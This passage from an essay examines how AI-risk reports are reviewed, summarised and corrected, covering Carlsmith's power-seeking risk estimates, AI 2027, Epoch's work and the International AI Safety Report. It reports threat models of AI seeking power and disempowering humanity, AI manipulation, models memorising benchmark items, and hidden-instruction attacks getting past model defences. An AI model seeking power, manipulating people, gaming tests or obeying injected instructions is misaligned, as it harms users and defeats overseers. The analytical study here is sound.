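| 3. Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe but attractive ones | 40% | 0.1% to 80% | 58% |
| 4. Some systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 10% to 95% | 25% |
| 5. They permanently disempower almost all of humanity | 40% | 0.5% to 95% | 5% |
| 6. This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 50% to 98% | 40% |
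| Overall | 5% | 0.00002% to over 77% | 1% |

In his sensitivity test, Carlsmith tried low and high values for the premises and got overall estimates from about 1% to about 40%. Six of the twelve reviewers gave estimates outside that range, four below it and two above. Readers who saw only the sensitivity test would have badly underestimated how much informed people disagree.

David Thorstad, a philosopher, gave the lowest total, mainly because he assigned 0.1% to the third premise and 0.5% to the fifth. If he had used Carlsmith's 40% for both and kept his other numbers, his total would have been 0.7%, about 32,000 times higher. Thorstad wanted a better argument for the claim that capable AI systems would tend to seek power because power helps with almost any goal. He also doubted that people would lose power permanently.

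Several reviewers disagreed about "warning shots", smaller failures that would alert people before a catastrophe. Leopold Aschenbrenner thought a dangerous system would appear in a world with many competing powers and other advanced technology, which could keep it in check, and he gave the fifth premise 20%. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led AI 2027, gave it 95%. He thought there were many ways to get no useful warning, and doubted that civilisation would respond well to one. David Wallace, a philosopher of physics, suspected that people would learn to understand such systems' goals as they learned to build them, which would make the third premise less likely.

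Kokotajlo and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, also objected to multiplying many steps. Each extra step tends to push the total too low, because people hesitate to give any single step a very high probability and struggle to fully imagine that all the earlier steps have come true. Kokotajlo's own probabilities for the premises multiply to 44%, but he put the overall risk at 65%.

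The direction of the argument matters too. Eli Lifland, another of the later AI 2027 authors, complained that the report asked how people might avoid a catastrophe, when it could have asked how they would reach a situation in which one was very unlikely. Suppose an author lists six things that must all happen for a catastrophe and gives each 60%. The chance of catastrophe is

0.6⁶ ≈ 5%.

If the author instead lists six things that must all go right for humanity to survive, and again gives each 60%, the chance of survival is 5%. The individual judgements look equally moderate in both cases.

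Carlsmith had tried to guard against this. In an appendix he reduced the argument to three premises, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, which again multiply to about 5%. He admitted that this was a weak check, because he was already used to thinking in six steps.

In May 2022 he announced that his estimate had risen from its original 5% to more than 10%. This moved him further from most of the reviewers, since seven of the twelve had given less than 5%. Open Philanthropy's arrangement allows authors to do this, and the reviews are public, so readers can judge his decision for themselves.

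### A second opinion from superforecasters

Open Philanthropy then paid the forecasting company Good Judgment $231,000 to have superforecasters review the report and answer further questions about AI. That was more than its grant to Epoch for worldview investigations. Good Judgment recruited 21 superforecasters, ten of whom it classed as AI experts. They worked alone in September 2022. Later, other superforecasters joined them on a shared platform where they could challenge one another. They gave their final answers in May 2023.

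In *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Carlsmith (2023) compared the superforecasters' estimates with his own. Their probabilities for the first three premises multiply to a 42% chance that developers reach the point where unsafe AI is easier to build than safe AI, compared with his 21%. Their probabilities for the last three multiply to a 0.5% chance that reaching that point leads to a catastrophe, compared with his 25%.

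The premise-by-premise comparison suggests that research money would be better spent on how companies and governments respond when an AI system starts doing serious damage than on when advanced AI will arrive. The two totals alone, 5% and 1%, wouldn't show this. The comparison also shows that part of the disagreement isn't about forecasting. Carlsmith regards the sixth premise, to which the superforecasters gave 40%, as largely a question of ethics, and he saw little reason to defer to them on that.

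The superforecasters' answers don't fit together well. Their median probabilities for the six premises multiply to 0.2%, a fifth of their direct estimate of the overall risk. Medians needn't multiply to exactly the direct estimate, but some individuals were inconsistent too. One gave probabilities for the premises that multiply to 0.4% but put the overall risk at 15%. In the first round, the group's probabilities for the premises multiplied to 0.9% and its direct estimate was 0.3%. By the final round, the product had fallen and the direct estimate had risen. A report that cites "the superforecasters' estimate" should therefore say which question they were answering.

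Carlsmith moved his estimate only somewhat towards the superforecasters' lower one. Their written arguments hadn't persuaded him, and he wasn't sure how far to trust them on questions about the distant future. He had also already taken into account that many thoughtful people think the risk is smaller than he does. But he accepted that he had to move a little, because a high number from them would have made him more confident.

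He also cited the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, in which superforecasters gave lower estimates than he did "even after engaging in some depth with the arguments". But a participant commented on his post that barely any arguing had happened in their subgroup. Paying people to review a long report doesn't guarantee that they will study it closely. Published comments give readers some evidence of how closely reviewers studied the report, and 17 of the 21 superforecasters allowed Good Judgment to publish theirs.

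### Quality assurance inside an institution

Open Philanthropy designed its reviews around one report, whereas RAND has standing rules for all its research. It introduced them in 1997 and last revised them in 2022. Its *Standards for High-Quality and Objective Research and Analysis* has six headings: engagement, inclusion, relevance, rigor, transparency and legitimacy. Under transparency, for example, research teams must document their assumptions, data, methods and limitations as far as they can.

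RAND applies the standards when a project starts, during the work, and when the product is ready for review. The first stage may be the most valuable for a quantitative report, because a reviewer who sees only the finished text can point out that an important input is weak, but the author has already spent the budget.

RAND's *Research Integrity* describes the review process as "robust and exacting". It lists staff training, project screening and compulsory disclosure as protections against conflicts of interest, and RAND also discloses who funded each published study. But the document doesn't explain who picks the reviewers, how much of a draft they read, or whether outsiders can see their comments. On those points, readers have to rely on RAND's reputation. It is a reason to trust a report, because RAND has more to lose from a bad one than a new research group does, but readers can't learn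 from it which parts of the report anyone questioned.

On Think Tanks, a site about how think tanks work, recommends a compulsory written review, with rules on which products need one, who appoints the reviewers and what criteria they should use. The National Academies in the United States have a stricter process, in which reviewers receive the complete draft and the original statement of what the study was supposed to do. The authors must consider every comment and submit a revised version, which one or two impartial outside experts then judge.

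Carlsmith's reviewers had no such arbiter, so he could leave an objection unanswered and risk only that readers might notice. An arbiter can require a better answer before publication, which protects readers who will never look at the reviews. But an arbiter may also push an author towards safer claims, and a funder may have commissioned the report to get one person's frank estimate.

### Hundreds of readers for AI 2027

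According to the AI Futures Project's *About Us* page, "hundreds of people" reviewed AI 2027 before publication. The website thanks 79 of them by name, including Yoshua Bengio, the chair of the International AI Safety Report, as well as Carlsmith, Cotra and Karnofsky. One of the 79, Nikola Jurkovic, co-wrote the timelines supplement, so not everyone on the list was an outsider. The authors chose what to do with the comments, and the page does not reproduce them.

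Neither number shows how closely people read. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of the AI industry, is on the list, but he wrote in *The "AI 2027" Scenario* that he had "read a little piece of it in draft". The authors had apparently sent him everything, including the research supplements. The website doesn't record how much the other 78 read. Being on the list shows only that someone gave some feedback and agreed to be named, but a visitor who recognises a sceptic's name may assume that he examined the forecast and found it reasonable.

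A simple calculation, with invented numbers, shows why this matters. If *n* people read a passage independently and each has a probability *p* of noticing a mistake, the chance that at least one of them notices is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

Suppose that a casual reader who looks at a model's code has a 5% chance of spotting a flaw in it. If fifty people look at the code, the chance that at least one finds the flaw is 92%. If fifty people read the story but only three open the code, the chance is 14%. One paid specialist with a 60% chance of finding the flaw is as likely to catch it as about eighteen casual readers of the code. These calculations assume that each reader's chance of finding the flaw is independent of the others'. If all fifty share the belief that makes the mistake look reasonable, the extra readers add very little.

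Before publication, the authors also tested their ideas by running more than a dozen tabletop exercises in which participants played governments and AI companies. Such exercises can show that the authors overlooked an option open to a government, but they can't help check whether a doubling time is correct.

After publication, the AI Futures Project invited criticism from anyone. It offered $100 for each error, at least $250 for changing the authors' minds on an important forecast, and $2,500 for a high-quality alternative scenario. It also offered to bet with people who disagreed. During this period, titotal published a critique of the timelines model. He claimed no expertise in AI and worked through the code, which was only about 300 lines long, in his spare time.

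The authors paid $500 for a more thorough review of that model than any they had published from their hundreds of early readers. But they had paid nothing in advance and could not have known that anyone would do the work. The critique appeared about two months after the scenario, when most of the early visitors had come and gone. Open criticism works best for reports that attract a lot of attention. A technical appendix that nobody discusses may go unexamined for years, however large a bounty the author offers.

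Answering public criticism also takes effort. In *AI 2027: Media, Reactions, Criticism*, the AI Futures Project replied to people who had reviewed the scenario in articles and videos. One critic argued that people can often tell when somebody is manipulating them. The AI Futures Project answered that it expected AI to be good at manipulation, but that its overall forecast would not change if AI turned out not to be. Replies like this help critics see which parts of a story the conclusion depends on.

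### The chair's decision and the right to dissent

The International AI Safety Report has the most elaborate procedure of the four. Bengio and colleagues say that, for the 2026 edition, outside specialists read early drafts on their own subjects. The writers then combined the drafts and sent the result to the advisory panel nominated by governments and international bodies, to 24 senior advisers, and to companies and civil society organisations. The senior advisers included the economist Daron Acemoglu and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. Another 71 people reviewed material informally.

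Bengio's powers come from the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), a short document of principles and procedures. The chair makes the final decision on the scope, the membership of the writing group and the content, down to the wording. The panel should meet at least twice while each report is being prepared. If its members disagree about the content, the chair and the secretariat try to bring them to a consensus, and the chair decides if that fails.

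Panel members then receive a near-final version. Anyone who still disagrees can ask for their view to appear in a footnote or an appendix. This lets a dissenting country protect its position without delaying everyone else. Objecting is also risky for the dissenter, because a signed objection may embarrass a government that supports the project.

The British government wrote these rules for the 2024 interim report and the full report that followed, and said they should be reviewed before any later one. The 2026 edition's account of its process doesn't mention a right to dissent. Anyone who quotes a finding from the earlier versions should check for a footnote or appendix that records an objection. Even if there is none, a panel member may have disagreed but decided the objection wasn't worth a public note.

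The principles require openness about the process, the sources and the contributors' interests, but they don't require anyone to publish the reviewers' comments. AI companies with a stake in the findings commented on the 2026 draft, and readers need to know what those companies asked for. Publishing the comments would let readers compare the requests with the final text, as they can with the reviews of Carlsmith's report.

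### What reviewers catch and what they miss

The 2026 edition had well over a hundred reviewers, but it still contained two unreconciled projections of computing power and a misleading summary of a forecasting survey. A careful reader without deep expertise could have caught both problems with a calculator and the original survey, but would have needed to compare pages that may have gone to different specialists.

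Reviewers are better at assessing arguments than numbers. Roodman criticized how Cotra combined the anchors in her draft, and most of the comments on Carlsmith's report were about his premises, definitions and the structure of his argument. An expert can assess these by reading, but to find an error in a model, someone usually has to run it, change an input and see whether the answer still makes sense.

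Even a perfect check of the code would not have fixed the growth rate in Bio Anchors, because better measurements did not yet exist. When a report's main result is a probability of catastrophe, there may be no error to find. The reviews of Carlsmith's report couldn't establish whether 0.4%, 5% or 65% was right, but they showed that 5% was one informed person's estimate among many and identified the premises that accounted for most of the differences between estimates.

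A commissioner can divide the review into three jobs. One person rebuilds the main calculation from the written description, without the author's help, and reports every place where the text and the code disagree. A second person checks the figures in the summary against the sources. The experts can then spend their time on the assumptions. This is cheaper than asking thirty experts to read everything, and the first two jobs don't require well-known reviewers.

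### Whether the reviewers came from one circle

Besides objecting to Carlsmith's premises, Thorstad has criticised effective altruists on his blog for basing important decisions on reports and forum posts that were never peer reviewed at an academic journal. A journal editor chooses the referees, who often know neither the author nor the funder, whereas Open Philanthropy employed Carlsmith and chose his reviewers.

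Some of the evidence for his worry comes from Carlsmith himself, who wrote that the people he talked to most about AI risk, his friends and colleagues, were "*heavily* selected for being concerned" about it. He expected this to distort his judgement in ways he could not fully correct. Garfinkel and Soares, who wrote two of the twelve published reviews, had commented on the report at an earlier stage.

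Some of the same people also wrote or reviewed later reports. Kokotajlo and Lifland reviewed Carlsmith's report, then wrote AI 2027 with others, and Carlsmith was one of its readers. Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, reviewed Carlsmith's report and read AI 2027. Garfinkel and Lifland informally reviewed the 2026 International AI Safety Report. At least eight of the 79 named readers of AI 2027 also contributed to that edition in some way, and one of them was its chair.

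Defenders of Open Philanthropy's approach can reply that its reviewers didn't share a view, since their totals differed by a factor of more than three million. Two of the lowest came from Garfinkel and Aschenbrenner, who both took the subject seriously enough to work on it. Journ

 review also has weaknesses. It usually relies on two or three unpaid referees, keeps their comments secret and can take more than a year. A report that combines philosophy, economics and machine learning may not fit any journal, and a funder who has to make grants this year can't wait for a journal's decision.

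These replies answer part of the complaint. Reviewers can disagree about every number and still share an assumption, such as that it is useful to put probabilities on these six premises. Someone who thinks the exercise is misguided is unlikely to agree to fill in the table, and a funder is unlikely to ask them. Using superforecasters partly addressed this problem, because Good Judgment, a company with no stake in AI safety, recruited them. But the company's business is producing probabilities, so its forecasters were unlikely to reject the format.

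The International AI Safety Report drew on a wider group of people, including critics of such probabilities, like Narayanan. Only a small share of the people named in it and in AI 2027 appear in both. A private funder can't easily assemble such a group, but it can pay one or two people who reject its starting assumptions to review the report, then publish their reviews.

### What nomination by governments adds

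Expertise is only part of the reason to have states nominate a panel. A British government list from July 2025 names 31 members of Bengio's panel. Only four gave a university or a science academy as their employer, among them Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Three were science advisers to governments or ministries, and many of the rest were officials or executives. Japan nominated the chief technology officer of Sony, Türkiye a director general for European Union and foreign relations, and the United States a lawyer at the Department of Commerce.

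Some panel members know a great deal about AI, and an official can spot a sentence that ministers will misread. But the writers already had the outside specialists and senior advisers for technical criticism. Under the panel's terms, members also have to "share and promote the findings" at home. A minister in Nairobi or Santiago may pay more attention to a report if a colleague took part in it.

Governments have a larger role in climate assessment, where their delegates approve the IPCC's summary line by line. The delegates have to reach consensus, so one country can hold up or weaken a sentence. Scientists are present to make sure the wording still matches the underlying chapters. In 2014, delegates reviewing the summary of the volume on cutting emissions removed figures that grouped countries' emissions by income, although the material stayed in the full report.

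The IPCC also publishes the comments on its drafts with the authors' replies. Its 2021 volume on the physical science of climate change received about 78,000 comments. The International AI Safety Report could publish comments and replies too, without giving governments control over the wording, but answering every comment would take time. Because AI changes faster than the climate, a report that took five or more years, as IPCC assessments do, would describe systems that people no longer used.

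The United Nations has tried another arrangement with its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the General Assembly created by resolution in August 2025. The Secretary-General proposes the panel's 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity, and the General Assembly appoints them, so governments have a say in who writes the report but don't bargain over each sentence. The yearly report is supposed to be relevant to policy without prescribing any. Appointment by the whole Assembly gives the UN panel a broader mandate than Bengio's, which began with the countries invited to Bletchley. It also makes the choice of members political, and a government that dislikes the findings can blame that choice.

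Either kind of legitimacy depends on countries continuing to take part. The United States had a nominee on Bengio's panel in July 2025, but the 2026 edition doesn't list it among the countries represented. Several American companies reviewed the draft, so the report had American expertise, but a US official who dislikes a finding can now say that nobody represented the government.

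## Dividing summary, body and appendices, and correcting the report after publication

Few people read a long report from beginning to end, so authors divide it into parts for different readers. The summary is for someone who has to make a decision and may read nothing else, so it needs to state the main conclusions and how confident the authors are in them. The body sets out the argument for readers who want to know why they should believe the summary. Appendices, spreadsheets and code, which most readers never open, are for people who want to check the work.

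A summary can leave out qualifications that appear in the body. On a page of key developments near the front of the 2026 International AI Safety Report, Bengio and colleagues write that AI agents can "reliably complete" some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. A manager who read only that page might hand such tasks to an AI system without supervision. About 25 pages later, they give the success rate as 80%, which they say is probably too low for many professional settings, and explain that the test tasks leave out common difficulties of real work, such as incomplete information. They could have included the success rate in the summary sentence.

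The table compares the layers of five reports.

| Report | Length | Summary | Supporting material | What a reader can rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's Biological Anchors | 169 pages | Karnofsky's separate plain-language article | a model in Python | the whole forecast, with new inputs |
| Epoch's 2024 report on scaling | one long web page | an opening section with the main estimates | correlations between the four limits, with reasons | the main sums, by hand |
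| AI 2027 | a web story with two endings | the story is itself the accessible layer | five research supplements and simulation code | the simulated dates, but not the story |
| Bengio, 2025 edition | about 300 pages | two pages of key findings and a ten-page executive summary | a glossary and 1,366 references | nothing |
| Bengio and colleagues, 2026 edition | about 220 pages | one page of key developments and a three-page executive summary | a glossary and 1,451 references | nothing |

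The *International AI Safety Report* got shorter between editions, partly because its scope narrowed, while its reference list grew to fill more than a quarter of the pages. The British government's page for the 2025 edition offers the executive summary in English, Arabic, Chinese, French, Russian and Spanish, but the full text only in English, so some officials can read only the summary.

### Recomputing a result and tracing a source

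The safety report's references let readers trace a figure to its source, while code like Cotra's also lets them change the calculation. In a technical supplement on power, Bengio and colleagues write that the largest training runs of 2030 will need 4 to 16 gigawatts, and cite two sources that readers can check to see who produced the range. Epoch's 2024 report showed the calculation behind its estimate of about 6 gigawatts, so readers can also change its assumptions. If chips become only twice as efficient by 2030, instead of four times as Epoch assumed, the estimate rises to about 11 gigawatts.

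Assessments usually have no model of their own. Their supplements explain subjects such as scaling laws (the regular relationship between an AI system's computing power and its performance) in more detail than the main text does. Anyone who wants to test an assumption has to go to the original research.

Nobody will check all 1,451 references. At ten minutes each, that would take one person about six working weeks. But checking a random sample is still worthwhile. If one reference in ten didn't support the sentence citing it, a reader who checked 30 would probably find at least one failure:

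1 − 0.9³⁰ ≈ 96%.

If only one in fifty were wrong, the chance of a clean sample would be 45%. A clean sample is therefore good evidence against widespread carelessness but not against occasional errors.

Bengio and colleagues also mark a reference with an asterisk if a for-profit AI company published the work or employs more than half of its authors. The 2025 edition has asterisks too. The asterisks are useful because companies produce much of the evidence about their own products. A table in the 2026 edition gives twelve examples of language systems, eleven of which have a source with an asterisk. The exception is Apertus, a model from Swiss universities and their partners.

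The rule depends on who wrote and published a paper, not on who paid for it, so Epoch's *AI in 2030* would have no asterisk, although Google DeepMind commissioned it. The labelling is also incomplete. Bengio and colleagues give no asterisk to the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind most current language models, even though most of its authors worked at Google. The paper on AlphaFold 3, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the structure of biological molecules, has none either. An asterisk is a reason to look for independent confirmation, but a missing asterisk doesn't prove that a source is independent.

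### Whether length is evidence of anything

After Alexander reviewed Biological Anchors in 2026, Eliezer Yudkowsky objected to the report's form as well as its conclusion. He argued that any bureaucracy can order a 169-page document with equations and graphs, and will somehow choose an author who sincerely reaches a conclusion that doesn't shock it. He retold an old story about a retired engineer who finds the fault in a machine, marks the place with chalk, and charges $5 for the chalk mark and $495 for knowing where to put it.

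Yudkowsky compared ordering the report to a $5 expense and getting the right answer to a $495 one. He thought getting the right answer depended mostly on tacit knowledge, which people learn through apprenticeship if they learn it at all. A dialogue like the one he had written against Cotra's method might convey some of it. He wanted readers to ignore page count and judge a report only by whether each step was valid and the answer was right.

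He is right that page count is a poor sign of accuracy. Cotra's 169 pages show that she worked hard, but she spent the least time on the input that turned out to matter most. A funder who treats length as a sign of accuracy will also encourage authors to write more.

But readers can't judge whether a step is valid unless they can see it. Cotra published her inputs, so other people could find the faulty one and replace it. When an expert's tacit judgement turns out to be wrong, outsiders may not learn which part to fix. They also need a way to choose between experts before the outcome is known, since two experts can both claim to know the answer.

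This defence applies to the model and the list of inputs, which would take up far fewer than 169 pages. The visible workings also took years to help, and a funder who relied on the 2050 date in the meantime gained nothing from being able to inspect them. Someone commissioning a report can ask for a complete model and a short body, with extra pages only where readers need them to follow or test a step.

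Sometimes the author should leave out the number. In the same dispute, a market analyst recalled having to estimate in 2015 how much carbon fibre carmakers would use by 2025. Reasonable assumptions gave answers that differed by a factor of more than a thousand. The analyst explained this in the introduction and used the rest of the report for a flowchart of possible developments and how to respond to each.

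### Short notes and live databases

A long report starts to go out of date before it is finished. In 2025 Epoch AI put more of its effort into shorter formats because its readers were busy and the industry was moving fast. It published 38 Data Insights, each built around one graph and one finding, and 40 issues of a newsletter, Gradient Updates. It also published 14 reports and papers, 30% fewer than the year before.

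Epoch AI's Data Insights are meant to be authoritative enough to cite, while individual authors use its newsletter for commentary and occasional speculation. This separation helps readers tell the organisation's measurements from one employee's opinion, which is harder in a report that mixes the two. If a Data Insight turns out to be wrong, Epoch can replace it within weeks without revising a long argument. But readers of a short note have to work out what the finding means for a decision. For example, a ministry can't determine how many power stations to approve from a graph of chip sales alone. For 2026, Epoch planned to make its material easier to find by adding pages that each gather its data, charts and publications on one subject.

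Epoch also maintains databases that it can correct one entry at a time, including one that tracks large data centres using satellite images and building permits. Forecasters can use the figures in these databases in their own models and update them when Epoch does. In a testimonial for Epoch, Eli Lifland said that the AI Futures Project had used Epoch's index of AI capabilities to estimate how fast AI software was improving, an input to its new timelines model.

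A figure quoted from a live database may later stop matching it. Philip Fox of the KIRA Center, a German policy organisation, told Epoch AI that a report on Germany's computing strategy had relied heavily on Epoch's database of computing clusters. If Epoch adds a cluster or revises an estimate, someone checking the report may find a different figure even though the authors copied the old one correctly. Authors who cite a live source should give the date and keep a copy, as Muehlhauser recommended for web pages.

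SWE-bench Verified, a test that uses real software problems, shows why live pages are worth this effort. In October 2025, an update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* included a chart, based on Epoch's data, in which the best score rose from 41% to more than 60% in less than a year. The update warned that some models had apparently memorised test problems. In February 2026, OpenAI announced that more than half of the problems it had audited had faulty checks that rejected correct solutions. In September 2026, Epoch rated the test "Flawed" on its live page for the test, *SWE-bench Verified*. People who open the October update still see only the chart and the older caveat.

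### The two Key Updates

Governments have timed the International AI Safety Report to their summits. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)*, prepared for the Seoul summit, called itself a snapshot of current understanding. The 2025 edition came out just before the Paris summit, and the 2026 edition just before one in India. A fixed date gives officials something to discuss when they meet, but new evidence can appear at any time.

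Work on the 2025 edition stopped on 5 December 2024, eight weeks before publication. In his added note on o3, Bengio told readers to bear in mind, for every risk assessment, that AI had become more capable since then. The note was honest and probably all he could do in the time, but readers still had to guess which assessments would have changed, and by how much.

When Bengio introduced the first Key Update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* in October 2025, he said the field was moving too fast for a single yearly publication. The shorter report covered advances in capabilities and what they meant for risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. For example, the best AI systems could answer about 26% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions written by experts, up from less than 5% for models from early 2024.

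The second Key Update followed in November and covered safeguards and risk management. Bengio and the writers reported that at least 12 companies had published frameworks for managing the risks of their most advanced models, more than twice as many as a year before. They also reported that attackers with ten attempts could still get past a model's defences about half the time by hiding instructions in the material it reads. They left the discussion of measures to make society more resilient until the 2026 edition.

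The writers seem to have gathered fewer outside comments on these updates, which may be why they could publish two in successive months. Both went to the advisory panel for technical feedback, but the acknowledgements list only five other commenters on the first and three on the second. For the full 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues list 71 informal reviewers as well as companies and civil society organisations.

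The Key Updates revise the account of the evidence on a subject but leave the earlier text as it was. Neither update lists the sentences in the 2025 edition that readers should no longer rely on. A civil servant who had quoted that edition in a briefing would have had to read the update to work out whether the quotation still held. A one-page table of old claims and new figures would have saved that work.

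### A forecast that aged within months

A sentence in the 2026 edition soon needed such a correction. Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI systems could complete software tasks that take people 30 minutes, with an 80% success rate, and that the length of such tasks had doubled about every seven months for six years. They wrote that if the trend continued, AI could complete hours-long software projects by 2027–2028 and days-long ones by the end of the decade. In June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute reported that METR's measure had reached 3 hours 6 minutes in May, three months after the edition was published.

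A short formula shows how early this was. If the length doubles every *d* months, the wait is

months = *d* × log₂(target ÷ current length).

Going from 30 minutes to 186 minutes takes 2.6 doublings, or about 18 months at seven months each. Counting from December 2025, when the writers stopped collecting evidence, AI would have reached 186 minutes in June 2027, about a year later than it actually did.

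The first Key Update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* had already reported faster growth. The length of task AI could complete at a 50% success rate had grown from 18 minutes to over two hours in a year, doubling at least every 4.4 months. At that rate, the 80% measure would have reached 186 minutes around November 2026, only about six months too late. The projection in the full edition used the slower six-year average.

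In their defence, they had made the forecast conditional on the trend continuing, and it didn't. They had also warned that test tasks are easier than real projects, so a score of three hours doesn't prove that AI can do three hours of any programmer's work. METR also released a new version of its measure, *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), between the two readings, which may explain part of the jump. Two readings are too few to establish a new trend. Even so, an official who had planned for 2027–2028 needed to hear about the new reading before the next yearly edition.

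Officials could have used the formula to make a first correction themselves. Starting from 30 minutes and doubling every seven months, AI would reach projects that last five eight-hour days in August 2029. Starting from the May 2026 reading, with the same doubling time, it would reach them in about July 2028. The new starting point brings the date forward by about a year without assuming that growth has permanently sped up.

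Publishers can correct some formats much more easily than others.

| Format | What the publisher can correct | What remains uncorrected |
|---|---|---|
| Short data note | one finding, within weeks | quotations from the old note |
| Live database | any entry, at any time | figures that other people have already copied |
| Model with code | an input, which readers can also change | the date in the original text |
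| Dated scenario | the forecast published beside the story | the story and its title |
| Key Update | the evidence on one subject | the wording of the full edition |
| New edition | the whole text | old copies, and decisions made while waiting |

Cotra's report and AI 2027 were followed by revised forecasts in separate documents, and readers kept quoting the original dates. A link to the new forecast at the top of each original report would have helped, because people who find a report through a search engine or a citation often don't know that the forecast has changed.

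Old versions also need clear labels. The British government's page for the *International AI Safety Report 2025* now carries a notice that the publication "was withdrawn". Readers could easily mistake this for a retraction, but according to the next line, the report has moved to its own website, where later updates and editions will appear. The page's change log has two entries, one for the original publication in January 2025 and one for the translations added in February. The new site is the first place to check before quoting the 2025 or 2026 edition.
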